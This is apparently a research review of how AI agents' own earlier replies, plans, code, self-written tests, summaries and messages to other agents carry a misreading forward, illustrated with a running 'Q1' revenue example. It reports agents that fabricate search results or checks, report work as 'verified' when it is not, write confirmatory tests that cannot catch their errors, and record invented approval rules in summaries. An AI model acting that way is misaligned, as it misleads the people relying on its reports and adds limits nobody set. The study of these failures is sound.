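A model's earlier replies also cause errors in ordinary conversations. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, had GPT-5.2 answer messages from 150 real chats and had a second model look for material wrongly carried over from earlier replies. The second model flagged 14% of GPT-5.2's answers. The most common fault was "intent override", in which the model stuck to an assumption or task from an earlier reply despite a new instruction. In one example from a smaller model, a user asked for reflections on a piece of code and got another version of the code.

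When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, all 96 faults they retested disappeared. This is partly to be expected, since unrelated text contains little that a model could plausibly carry over, but it does show that length alone did not cause the faults. One of the new answers apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in "my earlier replies", so GPT-5.2 had treated the inserted text as its own.

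### Errors that make further errors likelier

A model's earlier output can also affect how accurately it carries out a task it has understood. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that requires no planning or interpretation. The model gets a list of common words, each with a number attached. In each turn the user names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total.

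Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, some of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model made the right change to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an inherited error could not by itself lower accuracy. Accuracy still fell, and it fell further the more errors the history contained. They call this self-conditioning. They argue that this happens because a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue an error-filled record with more errors.

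With a history free of errors, even the largest models in the test, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3, were almost perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy dropped as the researchers added errors. Asking models to check their previous answers did not reliably help, and some made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Showing the model only its most recent turns did help, but that works here because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns.

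Reasoning before answering made the biggest difference. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason first were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest this may be because the training rewards success at the task rather than plausible continuation, or because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn afresh. Prompting Gemma 3 models to write out their steps, without such training, did not protect them.

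Reasoning models can have this problem too. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that wrong solutions in the context pull them toward errors with a similar structure, even when the context marks those solutions as wrong. The tasks may explain the difference, because a wrong solution gives a model a whole line of argument to imitate, while a wrong total gives it little. In Laban and Hayashi's tests, splitting requests hurt the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 about as much as the other models.

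Even full resistance to self-conditioning would not correct a misreading, because the running-total task counts a step as correct when the model adds the right number to a wrong total.

### From conversations to agents with tools

The closest direct evidence on agents comes from Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026). *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* tested agents in eight simulated environments, including mazes, household tasks and online shopping. It measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the context contributes to the next token. As the history grew, the models gave more attention to their own previous responses, while attention to incoming messages stayed fairly steady. The models also tended to attend to the matching position in earlier responses, as they would if they were copying them.

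The researchers then cut the history back to the latest exchange each time it reached 12 exchanges. Average scores rose for all three models.

| Model | Full history | History cut back regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 48.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 71.1 |

These models are small or old. The cuts removed the environment's messages as well as the agent's own text, so the gain can't be attributed to either one alone. GPT-4o-mini, however, did better with its full history in both the household and the shopping tasks. Finally, the study is about agents that repeat unhelpful patterns of action, which is a different fault from misunderstanding a request.

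Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They used other researchers' notes on the failures to estimate that something similar occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. They warn that judging whether a step in such tasks was correct is often a matter of opinion. Their search also counted notes about agents repeating earlier mistakes, which can happen for reasons other than self-conditioning.

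None of these experiments deleted only the agent's statement of a misreading from a long run with tools and then let the run continue. They therefore don't show how much an agent persists in a misreading because of its own earlier words and how much because the request was unclear. Li and colleagues also say their results may not extend to longer agent runs.

The effect could be weaker or stronger in agents than in chatbots. Some of an agent's tool results may contradict a misreading in a way that a simulated user never does. But the simulated users eventually supplied every missing detail, whereas the manager in the Q1 example sends one message and waits for the report. An agent also changes things outside the conversation, so deleting "Q1 means January to March" from its context would still leave the wrong months in the "q1_revenue" table.

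## How a guess passes into plans, code, tests and notes

An artifact is anything a run leaves behind that later steps use, such as a plan, file, test, note or summary. If an agent builds a guess into an artifact, it may mistake the guess for an established fact when it reads the artifact later.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, explain that most formats for passing on work record a decision but not how uncertain it was. A database query, for example, needs a start date and an end date but has no field for uncertainty, so an agent that is 70% sure that Q1 means January to March writes the same query as an agent that is certain. Shi and colleagues call this confidence laundering, because a shaky guess now looks like a valid component. In their tests, models were less overconfident about earlier output when they also received a signal of its uncertainty.

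The Q1 example can be extended with one step for each kind of artifact.

| Step | Carrier | What the agent writes | What is lost | What a later reader can still check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Plan | "Query sales from 1 January to 31 March, then draw the charts" | The manager's term "Q1" and any doubt about it | Whether each item matches the manager's message |
| 10 | Code | A function that labels January, February and March as Q1 | The reason for choosing those months | Which months the function uses, and whether the accounting calendar agrees |
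| 14 | Test | A check that the table's total equals the January-to-March total in the database | The fact that the expected total depends on the same guess | Where the expected total came from |
| 25 | Summary | "Q1 revenue table finished and verified" | The dates, and what the verification covered | The table, and the manager's message if the harness kept it |
| 31 | Message to a second agent | "Here is Q1 revenue. Compare it with the Q1 target" | The manager's message and the history of the work | Only what the second agent can open or ask about |

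### Plans

A plan usually restates the request in the agent's own words, and later steps follow the restatement. Wenchao Wang's blog post *Why AI Coding Agents Lose the Plot* (2026) describes a large case from a production project with about 300 turns of conversation and more than 1,000 passing tests. Wang asked for "the full pipeline", meaning machine-learning applications and the infrastructure they run on. The agent narrowed the request to the infrastructure alone as it turned it into a specification, then a design, then code. Wang writes that the wrong interpretation of "pipeline" spread through 15 files over 168 turns before anyone noticed.

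Wang's post is one practitioner's report and includes no logs that others could examine. According to Wang, the agent met an ambiguous term, picked a meaning, wrote it into code and later read the code as fact. Wang also claims that the agent cannot detect this drift because it sees only the previous step and never the original intent. That claim is too strong for an agent whose context still holds the user's message. It fits better when the message has dropped out of the context, or when one agent writes the plan and another carries it out.

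### Code and data

An agent can also put a guess straight into code without stating it first. In an example from *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a model solved a programming task in which a stack of cards always held at least one card. When researchers removed the sentence stating this condition, the model did not ask about it and wrote a faulty program based on a wrong interpretation. Someone reading such a program can work out what it assumes, but cannot tell that the task allowed other interpretations.

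Later work then builds on the code. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 98 development tasks, called milestones, from the histories of seven open-source projects. Agents scored over 80% when each milestone started from the project's own correct code, but no more than 38% when they continued from their own earlier work. On one project, scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The score rewards new features and penalises damage to old ones, so one early fault can lower the scores of several later milestones.

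Deng and colleagues also followed each broken test through the later milestones and had a model classify the original fault. In runs by Claude Opus 4.6, about 57% of the events in these chains came from logic errors, in which the agent had the right target but implemented it badly. The other categories were missing components and unnecessary changes. Most of these events therefore did not start with a misread request, and the study has no separate category for those that did.

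Success rates fall over a series of tasks partly because each task adds another chance to fail. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests. The agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time and 51% of chains. If failures were independent, a 95% success rate per request would mean completing 36% of chains, so the gap between 95% and 51% is not evidence that errors spread.

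Their better evidence comes from examining the earlier work each request built on. The table shows how often agents completed the next request, counting only that request's own tests.

| Failed requests already in the code | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 95.8% | 93.3% |
| One | 93.6% | 92.2% | 88.2% |
| Two | 91.9% | 86.0% | 84.4% |
| Three or more | 78.1% | 61.1% | 81.0% |

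Agents given the same request failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when they started from the developers' correct code than from the broken code, so project difficulty alone doesn't explain this pattern. Agent-written code that had passed all the hidden tests was almost as good a starting point as human code, which suggests that the mistakes caused the extra failures, rather than the agents' coding style.

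Each request in these chains started a new conversation, so an earlier mistake could cause harm only through the files, not through the agent's earlier words in its context.

The harm was larger in a study where the tasks depended more closely on one another. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents extended a single feature in stages. They passed the tests for a new stage's behaviour 70.2% of the time when the previous stage had succeeded and 22.6% when it had failed. The agents worked in one continuous session, so errors could spread through both the context and the code. Differences in difficulty between features probably explain part of the gap.

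### Tests the agent writes

At step 14 of the Q1 run, the agent recomputes total January-to-March sales directly from the database and finds that the result matches the total in its table. This test could catch a missing row or a sale counted twice, but like the date test at step 13, it can't catch the wrong quarter, because both totals cover the same three months.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much faulty code weakens the tests a model writes for it. They collected faulty solutions to short programming tasks and left out those whose faults were easy to expose. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, then wrote tests for the tasks. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written in a new conversation from the task description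 alone.

The models seem to have relied on the code whenever they could see it. Showing them the description as well as the code raised detection by only about two percentage points over the code alone. The weaker tests were at least as numerous as the better ones, ran a similar share of the program's lines, and in many cases triggered the faulty behaviour at least as often. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the weaker tests did worse because of the results they expected.

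A model that writes the test in a new conversation doesn't see the code, but it may still misread the request in the same way. If it sees only "Q1 revenue by region", it may well assume January to March again. Even the tests written from the description alone missed about three quarters of the faults.

Reading faulty code can mislead a model even if the model did not write it. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) studied this effect using real bugs from Java projects. One method was supposed to compare the contents of two pieces of text, but it treated identical text as different when the pieces were stored in different types of object. A model that read this method wrote a test requiring the wrong answer. Across 11 models, 3.84% of tests written from buggy code passed on that code but failed on the corrected version, compared with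 0.46% of tests written from corrected code. Only 2.98% of tests written from buggy code exposed the bug, compared with 8.51% of those written from corrected code.

About 94% of the tests that passed on the buggy code also passed on the corrected version, so they didn't check the behavior that the bug affected. A test that an agent writes for its own code is therefore more likely to miss a mistake than to require the mistaken behavior.

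Studies of complete agents have found both problems. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines 249 failed attempts to write engineering simulations. In 71 of them (28.5%), the program and the reference calculations used to check it shared an error or an unvalidated assumption, as in step 14. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes a case in which the agent's tests were incomplete but the code they did not cover was correct, and the code and tests shared no misreading. The agent was strong and had precise specifications, which may have prevented misreadings.

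Writing more tests doesn't expose a misreading if they all assume the agent's interpretation. *VerifierBench* (2026) calls this confirmatory self-testing. Agents in that study wrote programs to check solutions, and some of these programs imposed conditions that the task did not justify. The agents tested those programs only on solutions that met the conditions, so the tests passed. Similarly, fifty more tests on sales from January to March would not show whether Q1 means those months.

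An agent's own tests can catch slips, but passing them is weak evidence that the work is right. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) found that, among one type of coding agent's runs that passed a self-test, 25% to 34% had a faulty repair. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* that commands running the agents' own tests returned errors about as often on solved issues (19.8%) as on unsolved ones (21.3%). When they prompted four models to write more or fewer test files, the number of solved issues changed by at most 13 out of 500, and no difference was statistically significant.

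A test can also turn a guess into a requirement and reject correct work. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used agent-written tests to judge thousands of proposed repairs. Tests by GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 88.6% of the incorrect repairs but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. One test rejected a correct repair for not giving an error message when a certain setting was empty, although nobody had asked for one.

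### Notes and summaries

The instructions for summarising a full context can make the model more likely to record guesses as decisions. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces Codex's instructions, which list "key decisions made" and "clear next steps" as things to include. The next model then receives the summary with an instruction to build on the existing work and avoid repeating it. This saves effort but gives the model little reason to reconsider a decision.

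In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) examined 667 summaries from GPT-5.6 Luna's runs on simulated everyday apps. A second model judged whether each entry contained information from a tool result or an earlier summary.

| Type of entry | Share with no such source |
|---|---|
| Exact identifiers, such as names and numbers | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 21.0% |
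| Open to-do items | 67.7% |
| Pending requests from the user | 86.1% |

The high figures at the bottom do not mean that most of those entries were wrong. The user's request did not count as a source, so even an accurate restatement of it could be counted as unsupported. Min and Chen also describe the figures as upper bounds.

In 29 of the 35 failed runs they analyzed, the action that caused the failure followed a specific entry in the agent's summary, and in 15 runs that entry had changed the meaning of the task. One user wanted to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary reduced this to a to-do item about sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend had not asked for, even though the user's original message was still in its context. However, the 35 runs are a small sample and cover only ten task scenarios.

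Summaries can also turn an event into a rule. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) gave two small open models office and coding tasks with a record of what they were allowed to do. In one run, the agent tried to publish release notes to the wrong place and the system rejected the request. The agent then wrote in its summary that publishing the notes needed explicit approval, which was false. The model that continued from this summary asked for confirmation in all four repeats, but in none when Chu corrected the sentence.

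Such errors were rare. Invented restrictions appeared in 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of the other's, while false permissions appeared in 0.1% and 1.3%. In an earlier set of tasks, most of the invented restrictions followed an assumption in the agent's reasoning that an ordinary action needed approval. In those cases a guess became a recorded fact, although Chu traced this pattern only after seeing the results.

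The effect on later behaviour was mixed. Replacing false permissions with neutral text reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. However, Chu also chose that comparison afterwards, and the drop was smaller in a later set (from 17 to 11 in 48 runs). For invented restrictions, the main planned test showed no significant effect. In these experiments the next model saw only the summary, not the user's request, so it had less chance to spot an error than an agent that still has the request.

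Other errors come from what a summary omits. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that, in real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can often recover a lost fact about the code by reading the files again, but it may have no other record of an instruction like "don't touch the archive". According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), exceptions and fine distinctions are among the first details that summaries lose. A fiscal year that starts in April is such an exception, so a summary that omits it could introduce the Q1 misreading into a run that began with the right dates.

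### Messages to other agents

The second agent in the Q1 example looks up the company's Q1 target, which covers April to June, and compares it with revenue from January to March. It may then report a shortfall that never happened. Both figures are accurate and labeled "Q1", so the comparison looks correct.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured how an error spreads between agents by planting one false claim in a group and counting how many agents came to state it or rely on it. They then fitted a simple model to the results. If *k* of the agents that send messages to a colleague hold the claim, and each message has a probability *β* of passing it on, the colleague adopts it in that round with probability

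1 − (1 − *β*)<sup>*k*</sup>

| How the agents communicate | Fitted *β* | Share of agents holding the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Through one central agent | 0.67 | 100% |
| In layers, each passing work to the next | 0.92 | 92% |
| In layers, with messages inside each layer | 0.85 | 82% |
| Directly with one another | 0.37 | 98% |

In the last layout, an agent was fairly unlikely to adopt the claim from a single message, but had a 75% chance of adopting it after hearing it from three others. Repetition made the claim more persuasive without adding any evidence. Agents also rarely dropped the claim, with a fitted recovery rate of at most 2.5% per round.

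Passing work between agents does not always make errors worse. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 chains in which each model received the original question and all the earlier answers. In chains of three models, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

The difference may come from what the agents could check. Jamshidi and colleagues used questions about general subjects, where a later model can correct a mistake from its own knowledge. A model can't learn from its training what a particular manager means by Q1, so a second agent would need the manager's message and the company's calendar. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), a study of agents that each hold part of the evidence, found that honest agents could keep repeating a false claim after the agent that introduced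 it had left. It recommends that systems distinguish first-hand evidence from repeated messages. In the Q1 example, that would mean sending the second agent the dates and their source along with the revenue figure.

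## Why agents rarely notice the mistake or recover from it

An agent that has built a misreading into its files can still discover it, for example when a command fails, a web page contradicts what the agent believes, or another agent objects. Rahman and colleagues measured how often agents notice their first mistake and how often they solve the task despite it.

### After the first mistake

Of the 2,518 runs in the study, 1,851 were on Terminal-Bench, 565 on software repair and 102 on biological data analysis. Rahman and colleagues call the Terminal-Bench tasks "computer use", although these agents typed commands rather than clicking through windows. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. For software repair and Terminal-Bench, they also checked the right-or-wrong labels that earlier datasets, such as *CodeTracer*, had given every step. Judge models then sorted 6,967 mistakes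 into categories and searched what each agent wrote after its first mistake for any sign that it had noticed.

The agent never recovered in 69.5% of the runs with a first mistake, meaning that it did not solve the task. It never noticed the mistake in 38.5%, and in 72.6% it carried on with new actions or declared the task done without correcting anything. Rahman and colleagues call the combination of all three the "failure signature", but it occurred in only 13.7% of runs. They describe their results on noticing and recovery as directional because the samples are smaller than in the rest of the study.

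The percentages leave out many failed runs. Rahman and colleagues give exact counts for two of the four groups below, and the other two counts can be calculated from their percentages.

| Outcome | Identifiable first mistake | No identifiable first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 343 | About 800 |
| Failed | About 780 | 588 |

The 69.5% figure comes from comparing the two groups in the middle column. The 588 runs at the bottom right are the 43% of failures that had no single turning point.

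First mistakes were also more likely than later ones to be errors of reasoning or planning, which made up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes. Errors in carrying out an action, such as a command that the computer rejects, made up 24% of first mistakes but 45% of all mistakes. The judge models classed about two thirds of these action errors as consequences of something earlier, so most failed commands in a log don't show where the agent first went wrong.

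### Why software agents recover from mistakes they overlook

Recovery rates differed widely between types of task. Agents on software tasks overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time, yet solved the task 72% of the time. Agents on command-line tasks usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. About three quarters of the runs with a first mistake were on command-line tasks, so the overall figure of 69.5% mainly describes those.

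Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Suppose an agent repairing software edits the wrong line of a function. It runs the project's tests, one fails, and the error report points to the function. The agent changes the line and the test passes. It can recover this way without ever writing that its earlier edit was a mistake. On a command-line task, an agent may suspect that something is wrong with the server it has set up, but have no test that identifies the fault or shows whether a repair worked. Many such agents repair the wrong problem, which wasted more steps than any other activity in the failed runs Zhao and colleagues studied.

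Rahman and colleagues found that noticing a mistake did little by itself to help agents recover, as expected if feedback matters this much. Software agents recovered in 76% of runs whether or not they had noticed the mistake. On command-line tasks, agents recovered in 18% of runs when they noticed and 16% when they did not. Most of the noticing took place on command-line tasks, where few agents recovered anyway, and this is the only reason noticing looks harmful when the two kinds of task are pooled.

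The feedback explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by giving agents the same tasks with and without feedback. The mistakes may also have differed between software and command-line tasks. Rahman and colleagues' counts imply that agents solved roughly three quarters of the software runs with no identifiable mistake and 72% of those with one. On command-line tasks, they solved about half of the runs with no identifiable mistake and 19% of those with one. A marked mistake was therefore only a weak sign that a software run would fail, perhaps because many of those mistakes were minor or easy to undo.

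A project's existing tests also offer some protection against a misreading, because the developers wrote them before the agent started. In the Q1 example, the agent wrote the tests itself, so they didn't offer this protection.

### What gets an agent's attention

When agents in Rahman and colleagues' study did notice a mistake, it was usually because an error message had appeared. They caught the mistake unprompted in only about one run in seven.

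*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) separates the effect of the error message from the effect of the fault. Six models worked on 24 tasks with simulated services, such as a file system and a travel-booking site. In most trials, one tool call went wrong at a chosen point. Three kinds of fault were loud, meaning the tool returned an explicit error, such as a timeout. In the fourth, quiet kind, the call succeeded but returned a false value in the right format, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60%. A judge model then read the agent's response, without knowing whether there had been a fault, and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

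| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A normal result | 26.8% |

The last row is the baseline, which is how often agents report a problem when Kraishan has introduced none. Agents reported problems 32 points more often than that when given a wrong value, and about 65 points more often when given an explicit error. A line in the prompt telling the agent to check each result made no difference. Models that reason before acting noticed faults 9.3 points less often than non-reasoning models from the same family. They changed their plans more often, but the two groups recovered about equally often.

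A misreading is even harder to notice than Kraishan's quiet fault. When the agent in the Q1 example queries January to March, the database returns the correct sales for those months, so even an agent that inspected every value would find nothing wrong with them.

Models are also worse at correcting errors that appear in their own output. When *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presented the same errors as part of a model's own answer and as text from someone else, models often corrected only the errors in the other text. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average rate of 64.5% for this blind spot across fourteen open models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut that rate by 89.3%. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct most of these errors but did not start looking for them. A prompt to look again may not be enough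 to correct a misreading. Rereading the sentence "Q1 means January to March" would not reveal a mistake, so the agent has to compare it with the company's calendar.

### Failures that end on a correct step

Annotators had labelled the last step correct in 84.1% of the failed software and command-line runs. Rahman and colleagues call these failures silent. (One of their figures gives 83.5% overall, 70.7% for software tasks and 87.6% for command-line tasks.) The last step of such a run might save a file properly or print a summary that matches the agent's results, so a reviewer who reads only the end will see nothing wrong.

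For this percentage, annotators judged the agent's decisions, not the finished work, so a last step labeled correct doesn't mean that the work looked right. A run that failed without any wrong step automatically counts as silent.

Some failures have no single turning point. An agent might choose a slow method, test it lightly and run short of steps without making any choice that an annotator would call wrong.

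Some of these runs could also contain a misreading that cannot be seen from the labels. If the agent in the Q1 example had no way to learn about the fiscal year, annotators would label every step correct. The run would then count as a failure without a turning point, even though one assumption caused it. This is probably more common in office work, where requests are often vague, than in these benchmarks.

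### What the clustering of wrong steps shows

Wrong steps tend to come together, and a simple model shows how long a stretch of them would last. Each step is either right or wrong, and its chance of being wrong depends only on the step before it. Let *a* be the chance of a wrong step after a correct one, and *b* the chance after a wrong one. Once a run has gone wrong, it leaves that state with probability 1 − *b* at each step, so the average burst of wrong steps lasts

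1 / (1 − *b*)

For software repair, where *b* is 40.4%, this is 1 / 0.596, or about 1.7 steps. The model also predicts the share of all steps that are wrong, *a* / (*a* + 1 − *b*), and the share of runs with no wrong step. Both predictions can be checked against Rahman and colleagues' step counts.

| Quantity | Software repair | Command-line tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after a correct step (*a*) | 3.0% | 5.3% |
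| Wrong after a wrong step (*b*) | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Average burst | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Bursts of five steps or more | 3% | 11% |
| Wrong steps, predicted | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Wrong steps, actual | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Runs with no wrong step, predicted | 40% | 18% |
| Runs with no wrong step, actual | 54% | 55% |

The model predicts roughly the right number of wrong steps in total but spreads them over too many runs. In reality, more than half of the runs had no wrong steps. The model's predictions for error-free runs assume that every run has the average length of about 30 steps. Allowing for shorter runs would raise these predictions, but a command-line run would have to be as short as 11 steps to have a 55% chance of containing no error.

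A misreading can last for a whole run even when the labels show bursts of only about two wrong steps, because the labels record wrong decisions, not false beliefs. Suppose the Q1 agent had already seen the company's calendar when it chose the wrong months at step 2. An annotator would mark that step as wrong. At steps 18 to 24 the agent draws charts that match its table, and an annotator who judges each step on its own could reasonably label those steps correct. The record would then show a burst of one wrong step, although everything the agent produced afterward was about the wrong quarter. An annotator who marked every step that relied on the wrong dates would record a burst of nearly 30.

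The labelling method may have made the errors look more clustered than they were. *CodeTracer*'s annotators started from the failing test and worked backward, asking at each point which earlier step had caused the error. Because they were looking for chains of linked errors, they may have marked neighbouring steps as wrong more often than if they had judged each step separately.

Even with perfect labels, clustering would not show that one error causes the next. In a hypothetical benchmark, 90% of runs are on easy tasks, where 1% of steps are wrong, and 10% are on very hard tasks, where half are wrong. Within each run, whether a step is wrong does not depend on the steps before it. Across all runs, however, a step is wrong 3.6% of the time after a correct step and 42.5% of the time after a wrong one, because a wrong step means the task is probably hard. These invented figures are close to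 the real ones for software repair.

Early in a run, monitoring tools are little better than guessing at which of a model's attempts at the same task will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) examines tools that estimate whether a run will fail. The usual score for such a tool is the chance that it gives a failed run a higher risk than a successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. A predictor that used only how often agents failed each task, and no information about the run itself, scored up to 0.945. On comparisons between runs of the same task by the same model, it scored exactly 0.5, and real monitors that read the early part of a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55. The monitors did better later in the run.

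*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) compared the tool calls in repeated attempts at the same task, which removes the effect of task difficulty. It treated the calls that successful runs had in common as the standard path. After one call off that path, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it too. This is better evidence that one deviation leads to another, though something else in the run could have caused both, and a call off the standard path isn't necessarily a mistake. A misreading also might not show up in such a measure, because a query for January can use the same tool as a query for April.

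The clearest causal evidence is still the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, who planted the errors themselves. But the task was artificial, and the models trained to reason were unaffected. It's reasonable to think that errors cause further errors in realistic agent runs, but nobody has established how much of the clustering this explains.

### Evidence that no agent used

Agents may fail to recover because nothing in the run would expose the mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues at Villanova University checked this in 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. Most of the runs came from two systems that answer research questions. In Magentic-One, a lead agent directs others that browse the web, read files and write code. In CaptainAgent, a manager assembles a group of agents with expert roles.

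A separate instance of Claude annotated each run by reading it from start to finish and filling in a form with 38 fields, including where the error began, what evidence contradicted it and how the agents responded. Claude had to cite a place in the log for each step it entered, so that readers could check the entry. No human annotated the same runs for comparison, and Wang, Wen and colleagues expect that a human check might change some labels.

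In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 32 of those 68, the evidence was there before the agent made the error. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 runs and did not act on it in 60 (88%). In 41 of those 60, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, assigned to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

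*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes the same tendency in embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space. It uses the term "belief inertia" for keeping an earlier belief despite an observation that plainly contradicts it.

Wang, Wen and colleagues studied only failed runs, so the 88% is not the rate at which agents in general ignore contrary evidence. An agent that uses the evidence may well succeed, which removes its run from the sample. In Zhao and colleagues' study, agents in successful runs were far more likely to respond to an error signal in time. Some of the Villanova runs also ended before the agents had a full chance to recover. In 16 of the 29 Magentic-One runs, the harness supplied a final answer that no agent had written, generally after a content filter at the model's provider had blocked the lead agent.

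Still, in most of the runs, the agents already had the information they needed to find the mistake, so a lack of information does not explain these failures. They had to connect a fact they had received with a belief they already held, which is hard to do once they have stopped questioning the belief.

### Where the errors began

Errors in these runs usually began early, at a median of 18% of the way through. The failure became visible a median of 67% of the run's length later.

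For 88 runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues could compare the origin they had identified with the decisive step that people had marked, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. The two matched exactly in 40 runs. The origin came earlier in 37 runs, by a median of three steps, and later in 11. When it came earlier, this was usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption, and the agent acted on it at the marked step. Correcting only that step would leave the assumption in the plan or list.

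In 10 CaptainAgent runs, before the group started work, the manager passed on a garbled version of the task or a different task altogether, so the agents never received the user's question. They could work carefully and check one another's answers without finding the error, because they all had the same wrong brief. Only the manager, or someone else who could see the original question, could have noticed it.

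These ten runs resemble the Q1 example more closely than most of the sample. In 42% of the 95 runs, the original error was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a search result or a check it had never performed. In another 11%, an agent misread or dropped something it had observed. The study has no separate category for misread requests, so it can't show whether agents overlook evidence of them more or less often than evidence of other errors.

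### From noticing to repair

Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs. The agent that had made the error or the agent in charge flagged it in 17 of these, a tool or a checking agent in 9, and another agent in 3. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it.

Since all the runs in the sample had failed, complete repairs were bound to be rare. How the repairs failed is more informative. Magentic-One's lead agent keeps a record of progress and can detect when the group is stuck in a loop. It would then make a new plan that changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, and the group soon entered a similar one. The agent working on the snooker question did much the same.

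Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, tested how much it helps to tell an agent that it has made a mistake. The agents used several applications on a desktop computer. The researchers took 619 failed runs by six models, found the step where each run went wrong, and removed any unrelated earlier mistakes. They then returned each model to its own failed run at points up to 25 steps after the error and let it continue.

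Without a hint, the agents recognised that something was wrong in only 20% to 38% of these attempts, depending on the model. Rahman and colleagues' finding that "computer-use" agents usually notice their mistakes therefore doesn't carry over to agents that work through a screen. Desktop applications may produce fewer error messages than a command line. In one run, an agent reviewing a user's subscriptions skipped seven real payment records and invented the charges. It put the false figures into a saved memo and a draft post about 50 steps later, and neither application returned an error.

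Hu and colleagues repeated every attempt with two kinds of hint. In one, they told the agent only that it had made an error. In the other, they also gave the step, the application and the type of error.

| Hint | Task solved, three strongest models | Returned to the application where the error began, all models | Solved after returning, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 33% | 10% |
| An error exists | 24% | 39% | 13% |
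| Where the error is | 37% | 93% | 10% |

The last two columns cover errors that had spread to at least one other application. Agents that didn't go back to the source never recovered, however much they corrected in the later documents. When agents knew where the error was, nearly all of them went back, but only about one in ten of those then solved the task. The model had already failed all of these tasks once, so the rates would probably be higher on tasks in general.

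The hints helped with different kinds of error. Most unaided recoveries right after an error involved slips such as a wrong click, which show on the screen at once. Telling agents that there was an error mainly helped those that had misread something on the screen, because they looked again. Telling them where the error was mainly added recoveries from planning errors, which no agent had recovered from unaided. Of these errors, a flawed plan is most like a misread request, because each screen looks just as the agent expects.

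Delay made recovery harder. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered from 29% of errors when it resumed immediately and from 18% after 20 steps. After 25 steps, the screenshot of the original error was no longer among the 20 most recent, which were all the agents could see. None of the six models then recovered without a hint. That result comes from only 180 attempts. The error had also had five more steps to spread, so the missing screenshot may not be the only cause. Hu and colleagues then trained one of the smaller models on examples of successful repairs. It recovered from about 10% of its errors overall, up from less than 1%, but still from none after 20 steps or more.

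## Finding the first wrong step in a finished run

Agents rarely correct their own mistakes, so developers often have to work out afterwards where a failed run went wrong. Reading the logs can take a long time. For example, the 102 failed coding runs in one benchmark contain about 30 million characters, so researchers have built tools that search a finished run for the step that made it fail.

### The counterfactual test

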